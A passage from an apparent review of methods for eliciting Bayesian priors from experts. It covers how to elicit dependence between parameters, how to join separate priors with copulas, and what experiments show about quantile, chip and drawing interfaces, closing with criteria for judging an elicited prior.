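The teacher said her beliefs about the two averages were independent, but she may be wrong. She probably doesn't know how hard this year's exam will be, and a hard exam would lower both averages. If the correlation between her beliefs is actually 0.5, the slope's standard deviation is 0.50 instead of 0.71, and the standard deviation of the average at five hours is 4.3 instead of 3.5. Assuming independence would then understate how sure she is about the effect of studying and overstate how sure she is about the typical score.

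A third question, about the average at five hours, can reveal this. If the two original averages are independent, the standard deviation for this third average should be 3.5. If the teacher says 4.3, the correlation between the original two is 0.5. If she says 5, the correlation is 1, which implies that she knows the slope exactly. A teacher who answers "give or take five" every time out of habit would imply this without noticing.

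The conditions should also be far apart. If the facilitator had asked about students who study four and six hours, and the expert had again given standard deviations of 5, independence would imply a standard deviation of 3.5 for the slope, but her beliefs about such similar groups are surely not independent.

The 1980 method of Joseph Kadane and colleagues works back from quantiles of outcomes. It doesn't require independence, because the expert also revises her predictions given hypothetical results. If the method were applied to averages, the teacher would be asked what average she would expect at ten hours if students who don't study turned out to average 55. An answer of 80 means her beliefs are independent, and 82.5 means their correlation is 0.5.

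Hypothetical results for single students work less well. With a σ of 12 and the same correlation of 0.5, one student who scores 60 without studying should raise the expert's expectation at ten hours by only 0.7 points. Few people could report a change that small. As with the hypothetical samples in section 4, an expert who revises her predictions too little will also appear to believe in a weaker dependence than she does.

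### Asking about the parameters themselves

A facilitator who prefers to ask about parameters can try to choose ones that the expert considers independent. Here he can rewrite the teacher's line so that it pivots at five hours:

score = (average at five hours) + β × (weekly hours − 5) + error

In the worked example, her beliefs about the average at five hours (65, with a standard deviation of 3.5) and about β (3, with a standard deviation of 0.71) are uncorrelated, so two separate questions would give the complete joint prior. But the right pivot depends on what she knows. If her standard deviation at ten hours were 10 instead of 5, the pivot would be at two hours rather than five.

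The same idea helps with proportions that have to add up to one. Suppose the doctor's patients can improve, stay the same or get worse. Her beliefs about the three shares can't be independent, because a larger share for one outcome leaves less for the others. The facilitator can ask what share will improve and then what share of the remaining patients will stay the same. If she considers these two shares independent and answers with Beta(7, 13) and Beta(9, 4), her joint prior is a Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet has few parameters and may not fit her beliefs. Werner and colleagues report that Zapata-Vázquez, O'Hagan and Soares Bastos therefore asked for more judgements than are needed to specify a Dirichlet, so that the analyst could reject it if it fitted poorly.

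If the facilitator can't find independent parameters, he has to ask about the dependence. He might ask what slope the teacher would expect if she learned that the intercept was 55 and not 50. With the beliefs in the worked example, she should say 2.5. He might instead ask for a conditional probability, such as how likely the slope is to be above 3 if the intercept is above 50. She should say 25%, whereas independence would give 50%. The joint probability that both are above these values should be 12.5%. He could also ask for the correlation. To answer any of these questions, the teacher will probably have to picture students at different points on the line.

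### Experiments on six kinds of question

Researchers have mostly tested such questions on observed variables, for which the right answer can be calculated from data. The table adapts six of these questions to men's heights and weights. The answers correspond to a rank correlation of 0.5. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the men by height matches their order by weight. The three probabilities also assume that height and weight are related as in a bivariate normal distribution.

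| Type of question | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the correlation between height and weight? | 0.5 |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | Between 5 and 6 |
| Conditional percentile | A man is at the 70th percentile for height. At what percentile do you expect his weight to be? | 60th |
| Concordance | Man A weighs less than man B. How likely is he also to be shorter? | 67% |
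| Conditional probability | A man is taller than the median. How likely is he also to be heavier than the median? | 67% |
| Joint probability | How likely is a man to be below the median on both? | 34% |

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments and found that simply asking for the correlation worked best. The answers were more accurate and varied less than those from the other methods, and participants judged the question easier. Experience with the variables and training in a method each improved performance somewhat.

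According to Werner and colleagues, joint probabilities were the least accurate of the six methods and often implied impossible correlations. For example, someone can easily put a man's chance of being below both medians at 55%, overlooking that only half of all men are below each median. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency, while concordance and the verbal scale did reasonably well.

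Direct questions had less of an advantage in an earlier pilot study. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, asked 58 business students about three pairs of financial variables, such as the monthly returns of two stock indices. The average error was about 0.25 whether the students gave a correlation, a concordance probability or a conditional percentile. They underestimated the strongest relationship with every method: their average estimates ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 for a correlation of 0.95. They found it somewhat easier to give a correlation directly, rating the difficulty 3.0 out of 7, against 3.8 for the other two methods.

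Other evidence is mixed. Werner and colleagues summarise an experiment by Revie and colleagues in which the most accurate technique was to tell people the value of one variable and ask for quantiles of the other. Clemen and Reilly cite Gokhale and Press (1982) as showing that people with statistical training can judge a correlation reasonably well from a scatterplot, but Werner and colleagues cite the same study as showing that even trained statisticians find this difficult.

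*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging several judgements made assessments of correlations more accurate, and that adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods.

None of this shows that a teacher could state the correlation between α and β. The students in the pilot had already met the concept of correlation, and they judged variables that take new values every month, whereas a model has only one intercept and one slope. The difference is clearest with concordance questions, which require two cases to compare. Clemen and Reilly point out that these questions become awkward for something like a single population of tree frogs, because the expert has to imagine two populations, each with its own size and temperature. For the parameters of a regression, the expert would have to imagine two worlds, each with its own intercept and slope.

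An error of 0.25 in the correlation would also matter in the teacher's case. If the facilitator recorded −0.46 instead of −0.71, the standard deviation of the average at ten hours would be 6.5 instead of 5. If the facilitator recorded −0.96, it would be 2.7.

### Joining separate distributions with a copula

Once the facilitator has a prior for each parameter and a correlation, he needs a joint distribution that matches all of them. If both priors are normal, he can use a bivariate normal distribution. But the teacher may be certain that studying never lowers scores and want a skewed prior for β that excludes negative values, which a bivariate normal can't provide.

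A copula is a joint distribution of percentiles. It describes how often a high percentile of one quantity goes with a high percentile of another, whatever the shapes of the separate distributions. A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 says that any joint distribution can be written in this form:

F(α, β) = C(F₁(α), F₂(β))

Here F₁ and F₂ give the probabilities of values up to α and up to β, and C is the copula. The facilitator can therefore elicit the separate priors before adding the dependence.

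Clemen and Reilly use the normal copula, which has the same dependence structure as the multivariate normal distribution. A program draws from the joint prior as follows.

1. Draw two standard normal values with the required correlation, say 1.0 and −0.8.
2. Convert each to its percentile. These are the 84th and the 21st.
3. Read off the value at that percentile in each prior. The intercept is 55, the 84th percentile of its prior, and the slope is whatever value lies at the 21st percentile of the teacher's skewed prior.

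Repeating this thousands of times produces pairs of values that follow her two priors and have the dependence she specified. If she gave a rank correlation ρ, the program first converts it to 2 sin(πρ/6), the correlation used for the normal draws.

The facilitator, not the expert, usually chooses the copula, and a single correlation doesn't determine which one is right, because copulas with the same correlation can give different probabilities of joint extremes. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one quantity is in its top 1%, the other has a 13% chance of being in its top 1% too. With a t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation setting, the chance is 29%. This matters to insurers because a large loss in one line of business may come with a large loss in another. Werner and colleagues describe a method in which actuaries assessed the chance of this directly,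 by listing the causes of an extreme loss and judging how likely each was to produce an extreme loss elsewhere.

The normal copula also can't represent a relationship that changes direction. For example, a doctor might believe that a drug's side effects are worst when its effect on blood pressure is very weak or very strong. The correlation between the two could then be zero even though they are strongly dependent. Clemen and Reilly exclude such cases, though they suggest that transforming a variable may help.

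How much correlations matter depends on what the analyst wants to know. Clemen and Reilly give the example of an airline owner who is uncertain about ticket prices, hours flown, the share of seats filled and operating costs. Ignoring the correlations barely changed the expected profit but raised its standard deviation from about $20,200 to $23,600. Rough correlations were good enough for this decision. When Clemen and Reilly changed the non-zero correlations by up to 0.25 in every combination, the standard deviation stayed within 13% of its original value in half of the mathematically possible cases.

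### Drawing the relationship

Xiao and colleagues describe two tools that let people draw a relationship instead of stating it in numbers. In the Line + Cone method of Alireza Karduni and colleagues, people draw a trend line for two variables and then specify their uncertainty around it. Ratanond Koonchanok and colleagues use an interactive scatterplot, in which people tilt a trend line to the slope they expect and set the uncertainty of the relationship with a slider.

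A wide band in such a drawing could mean that the teacher is unsure of α and β or that σ is large. Predictions combine the same two sources of spread. One slider can't represent both, so before turning the drawing into a prior, the facilitator has to make sure that he and the expert mean the same thing by the slider.

The shape of the band also matters. If a tool interprets a cone as a set of lines that all pass through one point, say an average of 65 at five hours, the teacher would be claiming to know that average exactly, and the correlation between α and β would be −1. Her belief in the worked example looks more like a band that is narrowest at five hours and wider at both ends. She could draw it by marking a range for the average at zero hours and another at ten, which would amount to specifying a conditional means prior on screen.

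With several predictors, a drawing shows the effect of one while the others stay fixed. Low Choy and colleagues report that some ecologists with a good conceptual understanding of landscapes used software for such drawings. Field ecologists instead answered questions about particular sites using a map-based tool, and a much quicker spreadsheet recorded only whether each factor increases, decreases or doesn't affect the response. The three approaches produced very different results, which is worrying because each is a sensible way to ask about the same relationships.

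### What PriorWeaver keeps and what it drops

In PriorWeaver, the dataset tool from section 4, the teacher can express how study time, attendance and scores are related by entering a student who studies twelve hours, attends 90% of classes and scores 85. The program loses part of this information when it derives the priors.

In the dataset from section 4, study hours have a standard deviation of 4 and scores scatter around the line by 12 points. If study hours are the only predictor and average eight, the slopes across the program's resamples again have a standard deviation of 0.42, the intercepts have a standard deviation of about 3.8, and the correlation between the two is about −0.89. The program now has a complete joint distribution, but it then fits a prior to each parameter separately, which discards the correlation. As a result, the standard deviation of the average score for students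 who study eight hours rises from 1.7 points to 5.1.

The program could avoid this loss by keeping each resample's estimates together and using the 100 sets as draws from a joint prior, or by joining the fitted priors with a copula. Xiao and colleagues mention joint priors as a possible extension.

The program also ignores correlations between predictors when it checks the priors. To predict scores, it simulates new students by drawing each predictor independently from the values the teacher entered. If students who study more also attend more classes in her dataset, the simulated students won't show this. Suppose differences in study hours account for a standard deviation of 8 points in scores and differences in attendance for 6, the two predictors have a correlation of 0.6, and the scatter is again 12 points. Scores in her dataset then have a standard deviation of 17.4, but the simulated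 scores would have a standard deviation of 15.6 even with perfect priors. If she edits her cases to remove this mismatch, she will make the priors worse.

In this example, the predictions become too variable when the priors are set separately and too uniform when the predictors are drawn separately. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good match in the check doesn't show that the program has preserved her beliefs about relationships. Xiao and colleagues suggest drawing whole cases from the dataset for the check, which would keep each case's predictor values together.

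The regression model also limits which relationships can be captured. The teacher may enter cases in which attendance helps only students who study little, but a model with one slope for attendance cannot represent this pattern and will average the effect across students. Capturing the pattern requires changing the model, whatever method is used to fit the priors.

### Why more variables make every method harder

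Three parameters have 3 pairwise correlations, 10 have 45, and 20 have 190. Even an expert who could judge each correlation well would tire of so many questions. Falconer and colleagues list fatigue among the main sources of error in elicitation. They suggest splitting the task into parts or simplifying the model's parameters, but warn that a simpler model may no longer represent the real problem.

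The answers also constrain one another. If the correlation between the first and second quantities is 0.9, and the correlation between the second and third is also 0.9, the correlation between the first and third must be at least 0.62. An expert who says 0.5 has given an impossible set of correlations, although each is reasonable on its own. In the airline example, five of the 81 combinations that Clemen and Reilly tried were impossible in this way. A program can adjust the numbers to the nearest possible set, but the expert may not accept the result.

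To reduce the work, the expert can draw a network with arrows only between quantities she thinks are directly related. She then gives a correlation for each arrow, and the program calculates the rest. In a simple chain of ten quantities, she gives nine correlations instead of 45. Where several arrows point to the same quantity, she gives the later correlations assuming that the earlier quantities are held fixed. Any values between −1 and 1 then produce a possible set of correlations.

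Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, tested this with seven specialists in hydrology and flood risk. Each used graphical software to build a network for ten tributaries of the Meuse. The software showed the conditional probabilities that each correlation implied. For the nine tributaries with enough data, all seven experts' correlations resembled those observed in 106 periods of high water. This is encouraging, but river discharges are observed variables that these experts knew well. Leaving an arrow out of the network is also a judgement, because it means treating two quantities as independent once others are known.

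Conditional questions get longer as the network grows. If three quantities have arrows pointing to a fourth, the expert may have to judge how likely the fourth is to be above its median when the other three are all above theirs. Werner and colleagues report that experts became increasingly concerned as these lists of conditions got longer. If every quantity is a yes or no and the expert has to give each conditional probability separately, a quantity with five arrows pointing to it requires 32 answers, and one with ten requires 1,024.

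Relationships between variables are also hard to capture by asking about outcomes. A conditional means prior for a model with five predictors requires the teacher to judge the average outcome for at least six types of student, each defined by five characteristics. She may never have met students of some of these types. The more types she considers, the more similar they become, and the harder it is to believe that her judgements about them are independent. If the facilitator doesn't assume independence, the 15 correlations between the six averages have to be specified too.

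A drawing can show only two or three dimensions at a time. Six variables already make 15 pairwise scatterplots, and Xiao and colleagues expect that with more variables, PriorWeaver's fixed layout would quickly overwhelm people. Because the program discards incomplete cases, the teacher must also supply a value for each new variable for every student, even if she has no opinion about that variable.

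## Which ways of asking people handle best

Nobody can check a fitted prior against the doctor's true belief about θ, so most experiments test something narrower. Some researchers first show participants a sample, so that everyone has the same knowledge and the right answer is known. Others have people copy a distribution from a screen. Many ask people which method they liked, although people can like a method that misrepresents their beliefs.

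Which answer format works best (quantiles, probabilities, chips or a drawing) is a separate question from whether people do better with parameters or outcomes. A facilitator can use any of these formats to ask about either, so if an experiment changes both the format and what people are asked about, its result could be due to either change.

### Quantiles, probabilities and chips

Robert Winkler's 1967 study compared four techniques for eliciting a beta prior. People stated quantiles, described the density, gave an equivalent prior sample, or revised an estimate after a hypothetical future sample. Pitcan counts the study as an early success for sample-based elicitation, and people could answer the questions. But the two sample-based techniques tended to produce narrower priors than the other two. Updating too little makes the implied prior narrower, as section 4 explained, and people who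 underestimate how much they can learn from a sample would also name equivalent samples that are too large. But we can't tell which priors had the right width without knowing the participants' real beliefs.

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, compared two kinds of question from section 2. People gave either the value for a fixed probability or the probability for a fixed value. When the probability was fixed, they compared the variable with a probability wheel, a disc whose coloured sector shows how likely something is. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. The answers were less often out of order, and the resulting quantiles were more accurate and precise. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

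This favours asking the doctor how likely the response rate is to be below 0.3 (about 33%, if her belief is Beta(7, 13)) over asking her for a quartile. The advantage is small, though, and a badly placed value can easily cancel it. For example, the facilitator learned almost nothing from MATCH's default question about rates above 0.75. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues concluded that neither kind of question reliably gives better calibrated answers, meaning stated probabilities that match how often things happen. The hybrid method from section 2, which starts with the median, seems a reasonable compromise.

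The evidence on chips comes from very small groups. Johnson and colleagues (2010) had 12 specialists in pulmonary hypertension use chips worth 5% each to express their beliefs about three-year survival with and without the drug warfarin. Eleven found the format easy, and the median time was ten minutes. When the specialists repeated the exercise, their answers agreed closely with the earlier ones. This consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the answers matched their beliefs, since they could have made the same mistake both times.

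Grigore and colleagues (2016) invited 27 clinicians to state beliefs about prostate cancer treatment with both a histogram method and the hybrid method, and six completed the task. Those six found the histogram easier to use but thought the hybrid method represented their opinions more accurately. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but a facilitator who picks the format that experts find easiest may not be picking the one they trust most.

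### Drawing a distribution from memory

Much of the case for drawing whole distributions rests on an online experiment by Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild, published in 2014 and cited by both Pitcan and Xiao et al. The 619 participants were adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 appear on screen in about a minute, as if someone were drawing numbered balls from a bag, and then predicted what another 100 draws would look like.

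One group drew the prediction by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Another group stated seven quantiles. To avoid technical terms, the questions had people imagine the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and give the value of, for instance, the 26th. (Further groups stated a mean or a range.) The two groups' answers for the same quantiles compare as follows:

| Measure | Drawn | Stated |
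|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Average shift when the same numbers came in a different order | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of balls inside a range that should hold 80% | 82% | 48% |

These differences are large. The last row is especially relevant to priors, because the ranges people stated were far too narrow, while the ones they drew were about right.

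Some of the gap reflects confusion about the questions. Roughly 60% of the people who stated quantiles gave at least one answer out of order, such as a higher value for the 11th ball than for the 26th. A drawing makes this mistake impossible. Even after the researchers dropped these people, the average error was 26% larger for stated answers than for drawn ones. But when the researchers averaged the answers across people before measuring the error, the two methods were equally accurate. A facilitator sitting with one doctor would notice an answer out of order and ask again, so drawing probably has a smaller advantage there than it had online.

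The task also leaves out the hardest part of stating a prior, which is expressing uncertainty about something you haven't seen. Participants had just seen the distribution they were describing, but the doctor has never seen the rate she is asked about. In other experiments, people described quantities that were uncertain both because they varied naturally and because people didn't know enough about them. Their distributions roughly matched the natural variation, but they didn't widen them to allow for their own ignorance. They were aware of it but didn't know how to include it. A prior on θ consists entirely of uncertainty from ignorance, so a good drawing tool may not be enough to get its width right.

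People also make mistakes about natural variation when they have to work it out for themselves. In *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, Urminsky studied beliefs about results such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. People gave too much probability to extreme results and too little to moderately unusual ones, whichever elicitation method they used. Experts did better than novices but had the same bias. This suggests that a drawing helps people report the distribution they have in mind but does not correct errors in it.

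If the doctor has this bias when she predicts how many of 20 patients will respond, her prior will be too weak, because even a small overstatement of the count's spread removes much of the prior's weight (section 5).

### Copying a distribution onto the screen

A tool can also be hard to use for someone who knows what to enter. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (Crosetto and de Haan, 2023) tested for this by asking people to copy a distribution instead of reporting their own beliefs. The 372 Mechanical Turk workers saw a target distribution and were paid according to how closely they reproduced it within 15 or 45 seconds. Each person used one of four tools for 24 screens.

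With Click-and-Drag, which Crosetto and de Haan designed themselves, people place points and the program joins them into a curve. The second tool has a slider for each bin, and the third has a box for each bin where people type a number. The fourth, which imitates the forecasting site Metaculus, starts with a bell-shaped curve and has three handles for changing its position, width and skew.

The score is 100 minus the total difference between copy and target, in percentage points, over all the bins. A complete distribution that scores 60 therefore has a fifth of its probability in the wrong bins, because each misplaced point counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

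| Tool | All screens | 7 bins | 15 bins | 30 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-and-Drag | 61 | 69 | 62 | 52 |
| Slider for each bin | 49 | 70 | 52 | 26 |
| Typed numbers | 43 | 64 | 43 | 20 |
| Bell curve with handles | 47 | 48 | 46 | 48 |

Click-and-Drag scored highest overall because it worked well with many bins and little time. Setting 30 sliders in 15 seconds is largely a test of speed. With seven bins, sliders did just as well as Click-and-Drag, and typed numbers had the highest average, at 74, among people who made a real attempt at all but at most three screens. The roulette method uses about ten bins and the expert is not rushed, so the choice of tool probably matters less in an ordinary elicitation than the overall scores suggest.

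The handles are the closest of the four to the slider tools from section 2. They did reasonably well on symmetric targets (60) but poorly on targets with two peaks (37), which a single bell-shaped curve can't reproduce. Of the 95 people who had the handles, 93 made little or no progress on at least four screens. This exaggerates how frustrating the handles are, because the initial curve already earned some money and people lost little by leaving it alone. Difficulty ratings differed much less than behaviour did, with averages ranging from 3.8 for Click-and-Drag to 4.5 for the handles on a scale from 1 to 7.

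Crosetto and de Haan didn't test the columns of balls from Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, which they call a crucial omission. Hu (2020) compared this kind of tool, called a distribution builder, with sliders in four studies of accuracy and recommends the builder, other things being equal. No experiment described here compares the distribution builder with Click-and-Drag.

At the end of the copying experiment, participants used their tools to express their own beliefs about the highest temperature in New York City on the fourth of July, two weeks away. The scale had 31 bins, each 2°F wide. Among those who answered, 8.5% of slider users and 6.7% of those who typed numbers put all the probability in a single bin. Nobody did so with the other two tools. These people were probably avoiding the work of filling in 31 bins rather than expressing certainty to within two degrees. A facilitator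 who took such an answer literally would get a prior so narrow that the data would barely affect the posterior.

The actual maximum was 85°F. People who drew curves put more probability on the correct bin than the others did (5.7%, compared with 4.5 to 4.9%), but their average prediction was too high, while the slider users' average was about right. So even when the outcome is known, the best tool depends on how you measure accuracy.

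*Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* makes a similar comparison for beliefs about inflation, which matter for policy. A representative US sample stated the lowest and highest inflation they thought possible, then used two sliders to set the mean and variance of a beta distribution. The benchmark was a method popularised by the New York Fed's consumer survey, in which people give probabilities for ranges of inflation. An experiment like this can show that answers depend on the format, but researchers would need other evidence to tell which answers are closer to what people believe.

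### Experienced analysts and three displays

On the choice between parameters and outcomes, the evidence is thinner. Sarma and Kay, in *Prior Setting in Practice*, surveyed 50 people who had done statistical analyses, most of whom considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about Bayesian statistics. They gave everyone the same study to analyse. Its participants adopt either an expansive or a constrictive pose and then pump up a virtual balloon on a screen. They earn a point for each pump but risk bursting the balloon, which can take 128 pumps at most. The model is

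log(expected pumps) = α + β × pose

where pose is 0 for constrictive and 1 for expansive. The analysts had to set priors for α and β. They all did so by choosing a normal or a Student's t distribution and adjusting its centre and width, but they saw one of three displays:

- the prior on the parameter's own logarithmic scale
- the same prior converted to a familiar scale, which is the number of pumps for α and the ratio between the two groups for β
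- the results of 20 simulated experiments, drawn from the prior predictive distribution

The priors varied widely within each group, but Sarma and Kay saw no substantial differences between the groups. They could easily have missed a moderate effect with so much variation and only about 17 people per display, and they advise reading the findings qualitatively. The study also compared displays rather than questions. All the analysts, including those who saw simulated experiments, chose the centre and width of a prior on a parameter, so nobody answered the kind of outcome question described in section 3.

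Nine of the analysts then tried all three displays in interviews. Two preferred the logarithmic scale. The other seven disliked it, and one described using it as "performing mental gymnastics". They strongly preferred the prior on the familiar scale, not the simulated experiments. The familiar scale still shows a parameter, since the expected number of pumps is an average that nobody observes. The interviews therefore support re-expressing parameters, as section 2 suggested for the nurse's emergency department, more than switching to outcomes.

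In one interview, an analyst working without the conversion gave β a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because an effect of 3 or 5 seemed unlikely and most of the probability lay between −2 and 2. But a β of 2 means that one pose leads to 7.4 times as many pumps as the other, and the prior gave a 27% chance that the groups would differ by a factor of more than three. The analyst revised the prior after seeing the converted display.

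Even if the logarithmic display misleads people in this way, the survey may have found no clear difference because the groups were small and because some analysts did the conversion themselves. They picked a range in pumps, such as 0 to 128, took logarithms, and matched the tails of the curve to the result. With the other displays, analysts more often judged by eye how much of the probability lay above a certain value. Pitcan cites the study as evidence that a display can affect how experienced statisticians choose priors. The study supports that claim better for their strategies than for the priors they ended up with. Sarma and Kay think judging by eye may be the better strategy for ruling out unreasonably large values. If so, software could encourage it by showing the familiar scale.

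Converting β to a ratio does not help everyone. One analyst found ratios harder to think about than differences on the logarithmic scale, and another, who had never seen β presented as a ratio, found the converted display even more confusing.

### What analysts meant by "weakly informative"

The same survey shows that people use the label "weakly informative" loosely. Sarma and Kay judged from the analysts' explanations that 22 of the 50 were aiming for a weakly informative prior on α and 26 for one on β.

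For α, everyone could use the balloon's limit as a reference point. Of the 22 priors, 15 put less than 5% probability on more than 128 pumps. But some of them put so little probability above 80 pumps that they might be better classed as informative.

There was no such limit for β, and the priors' standard deviations covered the tool's entire range, from 0.2 to 1. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a 95% probability that the expansive pose multiplies the number of pumps by between 0.68 and 1.48. With a standard deviation of 1, the range is 0.14 to 7.1. The narrower prior carries 25 times as much weight as the wider one, although the people who chose them were apparently following the same advice.

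Some of this variation reflects different expectations. Analysts who knew psychology, or knew of its many failed replications, tended to choose narrow priors centred on zero, so that only strong data could persuade them of a large effect. Others wanted a wider prior than the tool offered, and one would have liked a flat prior from −10 to 10. If that range was on the logarithmic scale, its upper end corresponds to 22,000 times as many pumps, for a balloon that holds at most 128. Misreading the scale may therefore explain part of the variation, and Sarma and Kay say their data can't separate it from differing expectations.

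Unfamiliarity with the term "weakly informative" is a less likely cause. The survey recruited people mainly through its authors' Twitter accounts, and many respondents used Stan, a Bayesian analysis program whose core developers include Andrew Gelman, a prominent advocate of such priors. A facilitator who asks for a weakly informative prior should therefore also say what it is meant to rule out.

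The analysts also expressed doubt through their choice of distribution family. Several chose the Student's t, which has heavier tails than the normal, in case they were wrong about the centre. Those who felt sure of their range tended to choose the normal. An expert without statistical training could hardly express doubt this way, so the facilitator would have to ask about it in words.

### Beginners with two different tools

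Xiao and colleagues compared parameters and outcomes more directly when they tested PriorWeaver, the dataset tool from section 4. Their 17 participants knew ordinary statistics and linear models but had never done a Bayesian analysis. In sessions of about 80 minutes, each participant set priors for predicting students' exam scores and gym members' weights, using PriorWeaver for one task and a parameter tool for the other. In the parameter tool, people sketched a distribution for each parameter with the roulette method. Both tools showed the predictions that the priors implied, and people could revise their priors until they were satisfied.

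With the parameter tool, 15 of the 17 participants had trouble expressing what they knew. Ten used trial and error, changing the distributions until the predictions looked acceptable. The other seven started from what they knew about the variables and converted it into parameter values. One reasoned that a student with maximum study hours and full attendance should score 100, set up an equation, and concluded that both coefficients should be around 0.5. Participants also found revising frustrating, because they could see that some predicted scores exceeded 100 but often didn't know which parameter to change, and small changes sometimes shifted the predictions a lot.

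With PriorWeaver, a participant who saw an implausible prediction could add or remove particular cases. Participants' first priors already led to fairly sensible predictions, close to those from their final priors. They spent about as long on PriorWeaver as on the parameter tool, but revised their priors more times with the parameter tool.

Participants also rated PriorWeaver higher on every one of the following statements. The table gives the test statistic for each difference, without its sign, and the two-sided p-value that corresponds to it before any correction for multiple comparisons:

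| Statement | Z | p |
|---|---|---|
| I can express my knowledge comfortably | 2.87 | 0.004 |
| I can express my knowledge clearly | 2.68 | 0.007 |
| The system makes this easy | 3.02 | 0.003 |
| The visualizations match my knowledge | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| The final priors match my knowledge | 2.40 | 0.017 |

Xiao and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for the fourth statement. This is a mistake, because a Z of 2.28 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, and the correction they applied can only make it larger. The mistake doesn't change the overall result, since all five ratings favour PriorWeaver.

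The reason is less clear. PriorWeaver asks about variables instead of parameters, but it also asks for cases instead of probabilities, lets people enter relationships between variables, and shows predictions in the same form as one of the histograms that people filled in. Any of these could explain the difference. Four participants found its plot with a parallel axis for each variable tedious and hard to learn, so PriorWeaver may have done well despite some of its features.

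The participants were also unusual. Fourteen of the 17 worked or studied in computer science, human-computer interaction or data science, so they may have been more comfortable than most people with linked charts and synthetic data. A nurse or a teacher might find PriorWeaver harder to use, but might also find the parameter tool harder, so it isn't clear which way this biases the comparison.

The main limitation is that nobody knew what the participants believed. The researchers judged the predictions by whether they looked reasonable, and the participants judged their own priors. Neither judgement is a good test of a prior's width. As section 4 explained, the width depends partly on PriorWeaver's settings and has little effect on the predicted scores. A participant could sincerely report that a prior matched her knowledge when it was much too narrow. The five students who tested the method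 of Hartmann and colleagues also preferred questions about outcomes, but that test had the same limitation.

A fairer comparison would use one format, such as chips, for both kinds of question, and would have participants learn about the variables from data the researchers supply, as in Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment. The researchers could then work out what a perfect learner would believe about the slope and the scores after seeing those data, and check which kind of question produced answers closer to those beliefs.

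### Who does the converting

In both studies, people asked about a parameter tended to reason about a more familiar quantity. Sarma and Kay's analysts took logarithms of numbers of pumps, and seven of PriorWeaver's participants turned exam scores into coefficients in their heads or on paper. For these people, being asked about outcomes instead would partly have meant leaving the arithmetic to a program. A program does it more reliably, but relies on assumptions the expert doesn't see, such as the resample size in PriorWeaver.

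The way people used PriorWeaver also limits the case for asking for concrete examples. The tool is designed to collect examples, but 14 of the 17 users began with the histograms, thinking about each variable separately. Most of those 14 then moved on to examples of particular kinds of people, and the other three users started with examples. Several users said that pairs of variables were easy to think about, while one had beliefs about only some of the variables and struggled to complete whole examples. This suggests letting people start wherever their knowledge is clearest instead of requiring one type of answer.

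One participant wanted to describe beliefs in ordinary language or as rules. Xiao and colleagues consider natural language a promising direction and suggest that a language model could also point out implausible assumptions. A teacher could then say that students who skip classes rarely score above 70. The program would still need a way to convert "rarely" into a proportion of students and to handle contradictions between her statements.

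## What makes an elicited prior reasonable

Suppose the trial in example A goes ahead with 20 patients, and 17 of them respond. The doctor's prior was Beta(7, 13), so she expected about seven responders, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Under that prior, the probability of 17 or more was about one in 1,100. Whether that makes it a bad prior depends on what a prior is supposed to do, which researchers disagree about.

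### Belief, useful inferences and accuracy

*Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, the 2005 review by Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan, holds that an elicitation succeeds if it faithfully represents the expert's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. By that standard, the 17 responders don't count against the prior if it expresses what the doctor really believed. O'Hagan and colleagues point out that a parameter is a one-off. A die can be thrown repeatedly, but this treatment has only one response rate for these patients, so a probability about that rate can only be somebody's degree of belief.

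Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context*, judge a prior by what happens when an analyst combines it with a data model and data. In their example, a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among those of other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls, and an even chance that the true difference is larger than 8 points. But the share of girls among births is stable, differing by about half a point or less between the groups researchers have studied. With a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, the estimate falls to 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. The flat prior would have been harmless if the true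 difference could plausibly have been 5 points or more.

Gelman and colleagues focus mainly on default priors and set aside analyses that start from a belief about, for example, a treatment effect. Their standard still matters for elicited priors, because an expert's answers also affect conclusions only in combination with a data model.

Roger Cooke wants evidence that an expert's probabilities are accurate. His method of scoring experts, called the classical model, tests them on questions from their own field whose answers are known or soon will be.

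A prior can misrepresent an expert's beliefs and still be more accurate than one that records them faithfully. If the facilitator swaps the doctor's two hyperparameters in a typing error, he records Beta(13, 7), which has a mean of 0.65 and badly misrepresents her beliefs. Yet this prior predicts the 17 responders better, giving that exact number a probability of 6.3%, compared with 0.07% under the prior she actually holds.

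### Testing whether the prior matches the belief

Mikkola and colleagues take four criteria for elicitation methods from a 2010 review by Johnson and colleagues:

- validity: the prior captures what the expert believes
- reliability: repeating the elicitation produces the same prior
- responsiveness: the prior changes when her belief changes
- feasibility: the method doesn't cost too much time or money

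A program that returned Beta(7, 13) whatever the doctor answered would be perfectly reliable and very cheap, but neither valid nor responsive.

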